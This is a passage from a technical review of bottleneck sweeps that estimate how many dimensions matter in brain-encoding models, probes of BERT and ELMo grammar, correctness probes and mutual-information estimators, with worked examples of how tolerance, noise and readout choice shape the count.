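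| Bottleneck size | Floor-adjusted score, recording A | Floor-adjusted score, recording B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 25% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

At a tolerance of 10%, the saturation size is 1 for recording A and 4 for recording B, although the input is the same. Adding a thousand features that the electrodes ignore would change neither number. Wu and Pillow suggest summarising the spread with the participation ratio, an estimate of effective dimension:

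$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j d_j^2\big)^2}{\sum_j d_j^4}$$

It is about 1.2 for recording A and 4 for recording B. With only one electrode, a bottleneck of size 1 would always be enough, because a linear prediction for one electrode is a single weighted sum.

A small saturation size in such a sweep therefore means that the predictable part of the output varies in few ways. Mayo and colleagues' image decoders may also have small bottlenecks partly because the features they can predict from a scan aren't very varied. For language, there is separate evidence that the output is simple. Tuckute (2025) analysed fMRI responses to 200 varied sentences and found only two components that eight listeners robustly shared. One tracked how hard a sentence was to process and the other how abstract its meaning was. Together they accounted for only about 32% of the explainable variance.

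The formula is exact only for ordinary least squares scored on the training data. Paris and Finn used ridge regression, fitted a new map from the bottleneck to the brain at each size, and scored the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out data. For the fMRI data, where the response to a word lasts several seconds, they also had to merge the directions found at four time delays into one bottleneck. So the formula can explain why their curves flatten early but can't predict exactly where.

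### Tens of dimensions, and the 99% rule

Paris and Finn recovered full performance with 1–3% of the original dimensions. On the podcast data, the mean saturation size was 20 dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2's representations and 4,096 in GPT-J's. The result was similar across models, layers and recording methods. When they replaced the trained bottleneck with the representation's leading principal components, they generally needed hundreds of dimensions.

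These figures depend on a strict definition of saturation. At each bottleneck size, Paris and Finn took the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the scores across electrodes or voxels. The saturation size is the smallest size at which each of the five percentiles has reached 99% of its maximum. This rule is meant to catch cases where the average over electrodes levels off while the poorly predicted ones are still improving.

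The trained bottleneck saturated before the principal components at every threshold Paris and Finn tried, but the gap was larger at higher thresholds. The contrast between tens and hundreds is therefore partly a result of setting the threshold at 99%.

The rule is also sensitive to electrodes that the models barely predict. Paris and Finn ignored any percentile whose correlation never exceeded 0.005. This exclusion is hard to avoid, because without it the saturation size rose by about 1,000 for some combinations of model and layer.

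Most of the tested sizes were double the previous one, so a saturation size of 20 for a single curve would be an interpolation between 16 and 32.

### Why principal components need so many more

Principal component analysis ignores the brain data, so a feature that predicts brain activity may be spread across many components. Suppose every electrode responds to a single feature, which is the sum of equal contributions from the first 400 components. Reduced-rank regression can pass that feature on as one number. The first $k$ components recover a version of it that correlates with the original at

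$$\rho_k = \sqrt{\frac{k}{400}}$$

Reaching a correlation of 0.99 takes 393 components. This large number reflects how the feature is oriented relative to the components and does not measure how much information the electrodes share with the model.

Paris and Finn conclude that the directions most useful for predicting brain activity differ from those along which the representation varies most. This is true of individual directions, but the useful ones can still lie within the strongest components. In the example, the feature lies entirely within the strongest 400.

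*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) also suggests that the useful features are fairly prominent. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder had about 32,000 features, ordered from general to specific, and the earliest set alone could coarsely reconstruct the whole representation. In fMRI data from eight people listening to 200 sentences, the features that best predicted activity in the brain's language areas came mostly from the first 128, or 0.4% of the total. The directions that predict brain activity could belong to this dominant part of the representation without lining up with its first few principal components.

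Lepori and colleagues also found that an average of 18 features per voxel predicted responses nearly as well as the full 2,304-dimensional representation. The 18 counts the features used to predict one voxel's response, so it measures something different from the 20 in the podcast data. A linear bottleneck could always pass one voxel's prediction as a single number. The predictions for different voxels used different features, 828 in all across the language areas. A single bottleneck for all of these voxels might need many more than 18 dimensions, or fewer if their responses were similar enough.

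### When a narrow bottleneck beats the full input

In most of Paris and Finn's sweeps, performance peaked well below the full number of dimensions, and the narrow bottleneck often outperformed the full representation. A wide map can do worse on held-out data because it overfits. This couldn't happen on the training data with ordinary least squares, where adding a dimension never increases the squared error.

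The podcast has about 5,000 words, according to *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*. Holding out a fifth at a time leaves about 4,000 for training. A full regression from GPT-J has 4,096 weights for each prediction, roughly one per training word. The ridge penalty limits overfitting, and a narrow bottleneck limits it further.

Bunea and colleagues put a bound on this trade-off. Let $s_j$ be the singular values of the true signal, meaning the outputs that the best possible linear map would predict for the training inputs. If there are $p$ outputs with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the inputs span $q$ dimensions, the expected squared distance between the fitted and true signals is at most about

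$$\sum_{j > L} s_j^2 + \sigma^2 L\,(p + q)$$

up to constant factors. The sum is the signal that the bottleneck drops, and it shrinks as $L$ grows. The other term is the cost of fitting noise, which grows with every dimension. Adding a dimension helps only if its signal is larger than the noise that comes with it.

More data makes weaker dimensions worth adding, because each $s_j^2$ is a total over all the words while the noise penalty per dimension stays the same. Take 800 input dimensions, 200 outputs and a noise variance of 1, and ignore the constant factors. The penalty is then 1,000 per dimension. If dimension $j$ contributes $10/j^2$ of signal per word, its total over 4,000 words is $40{,}000/j^2$, which exceeds the penalty for the first 6 dimensions. With 16,000 words, the first 12 are worth including, so the best bottleneck size doubles even though the brain and the language model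 are the same.

Better regularisation can have a similar effect. Wu and Pillow predicted the activity of 37 neurons in the second visual area of a primate's brain from 111 neurons in the first. Ordinary reduced-rank regression did best at size 4. On the same recordings, adding a ridge penalty improved the predictions at every size and moved the best size to 7.

A saturation size measured this way therefore partly reflects sample size and noise. Paris and Finn used a ridge penalty, but their count would still miss weak dimensions that their data couldn't support. They leave open whether the limit comes from the recordings or from the language models. Repeating the fMRI sweep with one session of data, then two, and so on up to five could help answer this. If the saturation size kept rising, tens of dimensions would be a lower estimate of what brain and model share.

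Only the trained bottleneck outperformed the full representation, although principal components also reduce the number of weights. Overfitting therefore can't explain the whole difference between the two methods. A narrow channel helps with noise only if it keeps the signal, and a few principal components evidently lose too much of it.

### Transfer to other people and other recordings

If the trained bottleneck had mostly fitted noise in particular recordings, it should fail on a new person. Paris and Finn trained it on all participants but one, then froze it and fitted only the map from the bottleneck to the remaining person's brain activity. It again needed only tens of dimensions. For the podcast and fMRI data, it needed about as many as a bottleneck trained with that person's data included, and sometimes fewer. The difference was larger for *Cars 2*, where only two people were left to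 train on.

This is good evidence that the directions aren't specific to one brain. But in the podcast and film datasets, all participants heard the same words, so the directions could still be specific to one stimulus.

Moving the bottleneck between datasets tests this, and the results were weaker. A bottleneck trained on another dataset still predicted brain activity, but its performance rose more slowly with size than that of a bottleneck trained on the target dataset. The transferred bottleneck outperformed principal components from the other dataset in all six pairings.

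Part of the loss probably comes from the difference in words between datasets. Principal components use no brain data, yet they also did worse when they came from another dataset. Their loss correlated with the trained bottleneck's loss at 0.58 across models, layers and pairings. Differences between recording methods may account for some of the rest.

### What an untrained model predicts

The copy of GPT-2 with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on which words occur and where, because random weights turn different inputs into different numbers. Paris and Finn counted how many electrodes or voxels each model predicted better than chance.

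| Dataset and layer | GPT-2 with random weights | Trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, first layer | 350 electrodes | 275 electrodes |
| Podcast, last layer | 90 electrodes | 541 electrodes |
| fMRI, first layer | 144,979 voxels | 296,089 voxels |
| fMRI, last layer | 284,196 voxels | 317,423 voxels |

On the podcast data, training matters in the later layers. In the last layer on the fMRI data, the random model predicted 90% as many voxels as the trained one. The counts don't show how accurate the predictions were, so the trained model could have predicted the same voxels much better. But above-chance prediction in fMRI evidently doesn't require a model that has learned any language.

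In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) compared an untrained GPT-2 XL with a baseline on three other datasets. The baseline used only the position of words within a passage, sentence or story, and the word rate, which is the number of words in a given time. It accounted for more than 98% of the variance in brain activity that the untrained model explained. Position and word rate, plus fixed word vectors in one dataset, accounted for over 80% of the variance that the trained GPT-2 XL explained.

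Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to those three datasets. They also note that position can stand in for real linguistic processing, since activity at many electrodes builds up over the course of a sentence. Even so, position and word rate are simple enough to fit through a very narrow bottleneck. If they account for much of the score, we should expect a small saturation size, whatever else the language model represents.

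Paris and Finn's bottlenecks show signs of this. At small sizes, a word's position in its sentence and the uncertainty of GPT-2's next-word prediction were easier to recover from the trained bottleneck than from the same number of principal components, in all three datasets. The loudness of the speech could also be recovered more accurately from the trained bottleneck, although the language models had received only a transcript. Paris and Finn explain that the bottleneck probably keeps features of the text that happen to vary with loudness, because these help to predict how a brain responds to sound.

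A sweep could account for such quantities by including them as separate predictors in the regression, so that the bottleneck has to carry only what they leave unexplained. Lepori and colleagues did something similar without a bottleneck, always including a sentence's average surprisal, a measure of how unexpected its words are, as a separate predictor. Surprisal alone predicted activity as well as surprisal and the language model's features together in voxels that respond most to sentences that are hard to process, but adding the features improved predictions a good deal in voxels that respond to abstract or concrete meaning.

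## Grammar in language-model word representations

Researchers tried bottlenecks of varying tightness on language models several years before Mayo and colleagues did so in brain decoders. The language-model decoders took the list of numbers that a model computes for a word in its sentence and predicted grammatical information, such as the word's part of speech. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2021 and used ELMo and BERT, which newer models have long since replaced. ELMo reads a sentence in both directions with recurrent networks and gives each word 1,024 numbers per layer. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words, with 768 numbers per word in its base version and 1,024 in its large one.

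Researchers can edit a language model's activity while it runs, which is much harder to do with a brain. They can therefore also test whether a model uses the few dimensions from which a probe can decode grammar.

### Distances in the parse tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether these representations contain whole parse trees. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The mouse by the cat moves", a link joins "mouse" to "moves", although three words separate them. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them.

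Their structural probe is a matrix $B$ that turns each word's representation $h$ into $L$ numbers. Training adjusts $B$ so that the squared distance between two words approximates their distance in the tree:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{\text{tree}}(i,j)$$

Hewitt and Manning rebuild a sentence's tree by joining all its words with the links that have the smallest total predicted distance, then measure the percentage of true links recovered. The best layer of BERT-large scored 82.5% and ELMo's first layer 77.0%. Linking every word to its neighbour scored 48.9%, and an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 59.8%, so a good part of the score doesn't depend on learned grammar.

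When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of rows in $B$, accuracy stopped rising at 64 or 128 dimensions. They were surprised that so few were enough and that all three models they compared needed about the same number.

A saturation size of 64 to 128 dimensions partly reflects how long sentences are, whichever model produced the representations. In an exact fit, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them in the tree. Take three words in a chain, where the ends are two links apart. If the words sit on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance between the ends is 4 instead of 2. A right angle at the middle word makes it $1 + 1 = 2$, but this takes two dimensions. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, proved that a tree of $n$ words always fits exactly into $n-1$ dimensions in this way, with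 every link at right angles to all the others. Any exact fit has the same shape, so none can use fewer dimensions. A 50-word sentence therefore needs 49 dimensions for an exact fit, though an approximate fit can use fewer.

The probe can also rely on how close words are in the sentence, because linked words are often neighbours. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on BERT-large and two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and found that the probes tended to link words that were close together. In simple sentences, putting a few adverbs between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall, the probes did much better than raw distances between the models' activations, but they did no better for the most deeply nested links.

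Coenen and colleagues ran a similar sweep for word senses, such as the "bark" of a tree and the "bark" of a dog. They compared a trained linear map with a random one of the same size. The baseline, always choosing a word's most common sense, scores 64.8%.

| Bottleneck size | Trained map | Random map | Trained map, share of raw score | Trained map, floor-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3% | 70.7% | 100% | 100% |
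| 128 | 71.2% | 69.6% | 100% | 99% |
| 64 | 70.2% | 68.0% | 98% | 83% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 64.6% | 95% | 50% |
| 16 | 65.3% | 61.0% | 92% | 8% |

At a tolerance of 5%, the saturation size is 32 by the raw score and 128 by the gain over the floor. The random map keeps about three quarters of the gain at 128 dimensions. A narrow bottleneck that preserves performance therefore doesn't show that training found a special subspace, unless a random map of the same size does clearly worse.

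### Labels assigned at random

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, given enough training data and an input that identifies the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to detect this. A control task gives each distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. If "dog" is assigned "verb", every "dog" in the data is labelled a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

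On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the nonlinear probe is much better at memorising arbitrary labels, which is what the control task measures.

Hewitt and Liang then ran an early rank sweep, the classification counterpart of the reduced-rank regression that Paris and Finn later used. With only 10 dimensions, the linear probe still scored 97.0% on parts of speech, while its control score fell to 64.0%. Restricting the dimensions therefore reduced memorisation more than it reduced accuracy on grammar. In the same year, Li and Eisner compressed word representations by limiting bits instead of dimensions.

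The narrow probe's loss of 0.2 points is more than a fifth of the accuracy gained from training. An untrained recurrent layer over ELMo's word vectors already allowed 96.3% accuracy, because most of the score comes from the identity of the word, and training added only 0.9 points.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that control tasks differ from language in more than their lack of grammar. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best possible solver looks up each word's label and guesses the most common label for words it hasn't seen, so a control task tests memorisation of words. It doesn't show whether a probe has picked up some other shortcut, such as word order.

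### The smallest sufficient subspace

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, turned these side experiments into a systematic search. Let $R$ hold the full representations, $g$ be the best probe that reads them, and $S$ be accuracy on held-out words. They look for the smallest $L$ for which some linear map $\Pi_L$ to $L$ dimensions, followed by some probe $g'$, satisfies

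$$S\big(g(R)\big) - S\big(g'(\Pi_L R)\big) \le \alpha$$

This $L$ is a saturation size with tolerance $\alpha$, which they set at 0.05. No formula gives $L$ directly, so they tried every size from 1 to 32 and then powers of two, training the map and the probe together each time. The map is linear, but the probe after it is a network with a hidden layer. They wanted a probe strong enough to read the information in whatever form the subspace held it, so that the result would depend on the representation and not on the probe's limits.

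The three tasks used English newspaper text. The probe had to predict a word's part of speech (45 options), the grammatical relation between two linked words (also 45), or a word's head, which is the word it depends on. Each task had a control. The table gives accuracy at the saturation size, followed by that size, for some of the layers tested. Layer 0 holds BERT's initial word vectors, before the words in a sentence influence one another.

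| Representation | Part of speech | Control | Relation | Control | Head | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 0 | 81% at 4 | 77% at 26 | 83% at 6 | 47% at 256 | 60% at 13 | 80% at 7 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 88% at 6 | 80% at 128 | 90% at 5 | 38% at 256 | 77% at 13 | 79% at 10 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 85% at 10 | 68% at 256 | 88% at 6 | 20% at 24 | 76% at 20 | 65% at 11 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 93% at 5 | 88% at 256 | 93% at 3 | 40% at 512 | 84% at 13 | 82% at 17 |

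In layer 4 of BERT, six dimensions give 88% accuracy on parts of speech, while the control needs 128 dimensions for 80%. This largely answers the concern that a nonlinear probe could recover each word's identity from a few dimensions, since such a probe would do as well on the control with six dimensions.

The tolerance is generous, though. Hernandez and Andreas's linear probes on ELMo's first layer were 97% accurate with the full representation and 94% accurate with the five-dimensional one. That drop is within the tolerance, but it doubles the error rate from 3% to 6%.

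Those few dimensions may also carry little of the sentence's grammar. Four dimensions from layer 0 of BERT give 81% accuracy on parts of speech, even though that layer has no information about how surrounding words affect a word. Context adds only seven points by layer 4. The bottleneck seems to pass mostly what kind of word it is, which fits in a few dimensions because words of the same kind have similar vectors. Finding a word's head depends more on context. In ELMo, accuracy on that task rises from 37% in layer 0 to 84% in layer 1.

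Some of the smaller control sizes mean very little because accuracy was low. On the relation control, layer 12 of BERT saturated at 24 dimensions with 20% accuracy. Even the full representation reached only about 25%, so the bottleneck had almost no accuracy to lose. With an untrained BERT, the head control saturated at a single dimension in several layers, at an accuracy of about a third.

### An exception, and the gap between 6 and 64

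The head control is a problem even in the trained models, because it saturates at 7 to 23 dimensions, about as few as the real task. Its labels are simpler than those of the other controls because Hewitt and Liang had to define them for sentences of any length. They randomly assigned each word one of three rules: it attaches to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last.

Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control is too easy, and that with only three rules a nonlinear probe can find a boundary that memorises every word. Linear probes do worse on it, as they point out, but only by 1 to 9 points of accuracy. The gap was usually larger on the part-of-speech control, even though that control needed far more dimensions in most layers. The small number of rules may be enough of an explanation, since choosing among three takes at most 1.6 bits per word and choosing among 45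 takes up to 5.5. Whatever the reason, a size of 13 on the real task doesn't show that grammar is especially compact, because an arbitrary rule fits in the same number of dimensions.

The structural probe also finds links between words, but it needed 64 dimensions or more, partly because it has to predict the distance between every pair of words. That takes many dimensions for a long sentence, while the head task only requires predicting whether one word depends on another. The structural probe also applies a fixed distance formula to the bottleneck's output, whereas Hernandez and Andreas trained a network to interpret it. Hernandez and Andreas also accepted a score within five points of the best, while Hewitt and Manning looked for the size at which the score stopped rising. There is no single answer to how many dimensions BERT uses for grammar, because the number depends on these choices.

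A probe that uses few dimensions can still draw on many neurons, just as a small bottleneck on a brain scan can draw on many voxels. Hernandez and Andreas took a trained ten-dimensional map and set its input neurons to zero one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose removal did the least harm. They had to keep more than half of the neurons to stay within the tolerance. This count is an upper limit on the number needed, as they acknowledge, because a greedy search can miss a smaller set that works. They also didn't retrain the probe after each removal, and a new probe might have needed fewer neurons.

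### Does the model use these dimensions?

So far every result concerns what a probe can do with a representation. To test what BERT does with it, Hernandez and Andreas found a four-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of noun, such as singular and plural, and a three-dimensional one for kinds of verb. They removed one or the other from BERT's final layer. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the edited representation is

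$$h' = (I - UU^\top)\,h$$

They then gave BERT sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", with either the subject or the main verb hidden. BERT had to rank "author" above "authors", or "is" above "are", despite the plural "senators" in between.

Removing the noun subspace weakened BERT's preference for the right noun but did not affect its choice of verb, and removing the verb subspace did the reverse. Each removal therefore serves as a control for the other. BERT still mostly predicted nouns in the subject position after the noun subspace was removed, with their total probability falling from 0.85 to 0.82. These results fit the finding in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) that nouns and verbs in BERT encode singular and plural along different directions.

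This is good evidence that BERT's output depends on these few directions. But Hernandez and Andreas edited only the final layer, just before BERT turns a representation into word probabilities. The result doesn't show how earlier layers determine which noun the verb should agree with, or whether they do it in so few dimensions.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and found no statistically significant relationship between how well probes could decode grammar from a model and its overall score on BLiMP. This benchmark uses paired sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and the model should give the acceptable sentence a higher probability. A relationship might be expected if models use the grammar that probes find. The study used the structural probe and two variants, and none explained more than about 5%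 of the variation in overall BLiMP scores.

Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even that result because a control probe, trained to recover similarities between word meanings, predicted scores on a BLiMP test of irregular word forms when it should not have.

For individual sentences, they also compared whether the probe found the link that mattered with whether the model preferred the right sentence. On three of four difficult sets, the two results matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, around the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses.

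The models may still use the trees. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions, and the models all did fairly well on BLiMP, which left little variation to explain. Every model could rely on similar internal trees and still fail for other reasons, such as not knowing an irregular plural. The study does undermine the use of probe accuracy as a measure of how good a model's grammar is.

Intervention experiments using BLiMP give more positive results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the 1% of neurons most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random neurons. The effect ranged from under 1% to about 21% across the seven models.

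Random controls matter here because any deletion does some damage. *H-Probes* (2026) adapted the structural probe to the branching steps of a reasoning problem. Removing the resulting subspace from a 14-billion-parameter model lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 5.5 points, but removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 2.8. About half of the drop therefore does not depend on which subspace was removed.

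### Copies elsewhere

An intervention can also wrongly suggest that a model ignores some information, because the model may read a different copy from the one the probe found, as in Jiang's two-number example. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much BERT's word representations reveal about each word's depth in the parse tree. The first half of the 768 numbers in each representation carried about 3.2 bits, the second half 3.8 bits, and both together only 3.9 bits, so nearly all the depth information in the first half is also in the second.

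Tucker and colleagues' remedy was to hide a random part of the input at each training step, which forces the probe to learn every copy. They tested it on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where the missing verb is singular or plural depending on the parse. Edits guided by the new probes shifted BERT's choice of verb much more than edits guided by an ordinary probe of word depth, which had little effect.

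Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for copies by removing a subspace and training a new probe, as Jiang did with parity. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same mathematics problems in eleven languages, and removed directions along which the languages differed. One method used the differences between the languages' average activity, which span at most ten dimensions. The other used the differences between translations of the same problem, and could remove up to 100 dimensions.

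Before any removal, a linear probe identified the language perfectly. After Punglia and colleagues took out the ten dimensions from the averages, the same probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, where chance was about 9%, so it had relied heavily on that small subspace. In the fourth model, its accuracy stayed at 95%. But a probe retrained on what was left scored at least 99.7% in every condition they tried, including the removal of 100 dimensions.

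Removing the strongest principal components, chosen without language labels, made the frozen probe fail just as badly in the same three models. A drop in a frozen probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the removed subspace was specific to language.

Some of the information that survived may not be a redundant copy. Punglia and colleagues found the subspaces on one set of problems and tested the probes on another. On the original set, removing all ten dimensions makes the languages' average activity identical, so in theory a linear probe trained in the usual way has nothing to learn from. The near-perfect scores suggest that the averages still differed on the new problems, along directions that weren't found using the original set. Repeating the test on held-out problems from the original set would help distinguish redundancy from poor transfer.

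They also edited one of the models while it was solving problems. The edit that raised accuracy most, from 62.8% to 65.8%, did so partly by making the model answer in the wrong language. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. An intervention that changes behaviour in the expected direction may therefore do so for an unexpected reason.

### Right and wrong answers

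More recent sweeps cover properties other than grammar. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many dimensions separate correct from incorrect answers in 11 models, from GPT-2 to a 14-billion-parameter model. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. For the bottleneck, they used partial least squares, which keeps the directions that vary most closely with correctness. The score was the probability that a random correct answer ranks above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

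Every model's score peaked between 2 and 8 dimensions and then fell. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.76 at 3 dimensions and 0.62 at 32, while the largest model barely changed, from 0.95 at 2 to 0.94 at 32. Cho and colleagues argue that if the signal were spread over many directions, adding more should not lower the score. This doesn't follow when labels are scarce, because weak but genuine directions can add more noise than signal, as in the brain-prediction sweeps, and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. The three GPT-2 models also scored 0.80 to 0.84 with a regularised probe that apparently read the full representation, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 at the peak of the sweep, so the remaining dimensions probably hold something useful.

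Cho and colleagues are careful about what their three causal tests can establish:

- **Steering** adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's activity as it writes. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this moved the error rate between 52% and 61%, while random directions moved it by less than one point. The direction affects the output, but there could be many others like it.
- **Erasure** removes the signal, and detection fell to chance in all five models tested. With only two classes, however, removing a single direction is enough in theory to do this, so the result is the same whether the model uses one dimension or eight.
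- **Distributed alignment search** trains a subspace of a chosen size so that swapping its contents between a correct and an incorrect example reverses the predicted correctness. The best sizes in five models were between 1 and 5.

Only the alignment search provides evidence about size, and Cho and colleagues base their claim of at most five causal dimensions on it alone. But the search is itself a sweep with a trained map, so its peak can also depend on the amount of data. It finds a small subspace that is enough to reverse the prediction, but other subspaces might also be enough.

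The dimension count also applies to only one dataset at a time. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions. A probe trained only on a fourth set scored 0.99, but the direction that separated right from wrong in that set was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets together raised scores on unfamiliar ones to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five larger models tested. A few dimensions may be enough for each kind of question, but many kinds together could need considerably more.

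## Tests on data whose true dimension is known

Nobody knows how many dimensions a brain uses for a photograph, or a language model for grammar, so those sweeps can't be checked against a known answer. Gulati and colleagues built artificial data from a known number of hidden variables and tested whether a sweep would find that number. The sweep found it only when the part of the model that reads the bottleneck was flexible enough. With a simpler readout, data with one hidden variable seemed to need about seven dimensions.

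Their data come as pairs of views, $X$ and $Y$, such as the past and future of a video. One network compresses $X$ to $L$ numbers, $Z_X$, and another compresses $Y$ to $L$ numbers, $Z_Y$. The goal is the smallest $L$ for which

$$I(Z_X;Z_Y) \approx I(X;Y)$$

The score here is mutual information. It doesn't depend on a generator whose prior could raise it, and its floor is known in advance to be zero bits, because unrelated views share no information.

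### Telling true pairs from mismatched ones

Computing mutual information from its definition requires the probability of every combination of values, which is hopeless for views with 500 numbers each. A neural network can estimate it by learning which views belong together. With a batch of $N$ pairs, it works like this:

1. The encoders compress every $x$ and every $y$ to $L$ numbers.
2. A readout gives each of the $N^2$ combinations a score, $T(x_i, y_j)$. Only $N$ of these combinations are true pairs.
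3. For each $x_i$, exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives every candidate $y_j$ a probability of being the partner.
4. Training adjusts the encoders and the readout to raise the probability of the true partner.

The estimate compares that probability with the $1/N$ expected from guessing:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log_2 \frac{e^{T(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{T(x_i,y_j)}}$$

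In a batch of 128, a network that gives every candidate the same probability scores 0 bits. One that always narrows the candidates to 32 equally likely ones scores 2 bits, and one that always gives the correct candidate a probability of 1 scores the maximum of 7 bits. Gulati and colleagues also run the matching from $y$ to $x$ and average the two results.

Up to a constant, the best possible score for a pair is

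$$T^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This function measures how much more often the two values occur together than they would by chance. If a readout can't compute it from $L$ numbers per view, the estimate can be too low at that size even when the numbers contain all the shared information.

### Three readouts

In the first main test, each view has four hidden Gaussian variables. Each variable correlates at 0.71 with its counterpart in the other view, so the two views share half a bit of information per variable and 2 bits in total. A fixed map, either linear or a random neural network, turns the four variables into 500 observed numbers.

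The second test has only one hidden variable per view, but plotted against each other, the two variables form eight overlapping clusters whose centres lie on a ring. When one variable is 0, the other is likely to be near 0 or ±2, but not near ±1.

Gulati and colleagues compared three readouts. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of $X$ and the weighted sum of $Y$ that correlate most strongly, then the next-best pair, and so on. Its bottleneck size is the number of pairs it keeps. The dot product multiplies the two compressed views number by number and adds up the products. The hybrid readout feeds both compressed views into a small neural network. The neural readouts couldn't overfit because every training step used fresh data.

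| Readout | Four Gaussian variables, linear map | Four Gaussian variables, nonlinear map | One variable, eight clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | 4 | fails | fails |
| Dot product | 5 | 5 | far more than 1 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Canonical correlation worked only when the variables were Gaussian and the map was linear. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) explains that the method fails on nonlinear data because it approximates a curved relation with more and more straight ones. Each additional pair of canonical variables therefore raises the estimate, which never levels off.

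### Why a simple readout inflates the bottleneck

Suppose each view has one hidden variable, $u$ or $v$, and the two are nearly equal in true pairs. A good score is highest when they match, as $-(u-v)^2$ is. With one number per view, a dot product of the variables themselves can only offer $uv$. If $u = 1$, this gives $v = 3$ a higher score than $v = 1$, so it favours large values over matching ones. Expanding the square shows what is missing:

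$$-(u-v)^2 = 2uv - u^2 - v^2 = (2u,\,-u^2,\,1)\cdot(v,\,1,\,-v^2)$$

A dot product can therefore produce the right score, but this way it takes three numbers per view. The extra numbers add no information, since $u^2$ can be computed from $u$. They are included only because the readout can't do that arithmetic.

The best score for correlated Gaussian variables contains the same kinds of term, so $K$ hidden variables need at most $K+2$ dimensions. In the experiments $K+1$ were enough, probably because the encoders found a more compact solution. If $u$ and $v$ are the angles of two points on a unit circle, the dot product of the points is $\cos(u-v)$, which is largest when the angles match and needs only two numbers per view. For a single hidden variable, Gulati and colleagues calculated that this arrangement comes within about 0.04 bits of the true information, a gap too small for their experiments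 to detect.

With trainable squared terms added to the dot product, the saturation size for the four Gaussian variables fell from 5 to 4. This is strong evidence that the fifth dimension came from the readout, not the data.

The clusters are harder for a dot product because the score must have several separate peaks for the same value of $u$. Gulati and colleagues conjecture that the encoders divide the data into roughly Gaussian patches, and that the number of patches determines the number of dimensions. In support of this, the dot product's estimate fell when they went from three clusters to four, which merge in pairs.

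Decoders with a linear second stage, such as the bottlenecked version of Brain-Diffuser, can have a similar problem. Suppose three image features equal $u$, $u^2$ and $u^3$, where $u$ is a single property of the scene. A nonlinear second stage could compute all three from one number, but a linear one needs three. The 50 dimensions for Brain-Diffuser and the 20 that Paris and Finn found for the podcast recordings may therefore overstate how many underlying variables the decoder needs to reach the same score.

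More flexibility isn't always better, though. Interleaving the digits of four numbers packs them into one, so mutual information alone can't distinguish four dimensions from one. The hybrid readout presumably returned 4 because small networks learn fairly smooth maps and don't discover such codes. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends on the choice of network, and that the conditions under which it works still need to be formalised.

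### One oversized model instead of a sweep

Gulati and colleagues trained ten models at each bottleneck size, so a sweep takes a lot of compute. They noticed that models with more dimensions than they needed concentrated the shared signal in about the right number of dimensions and left the rest nearly unused. One oversized model, with 64 dimensions in their tests, could therefore replace the sweep.

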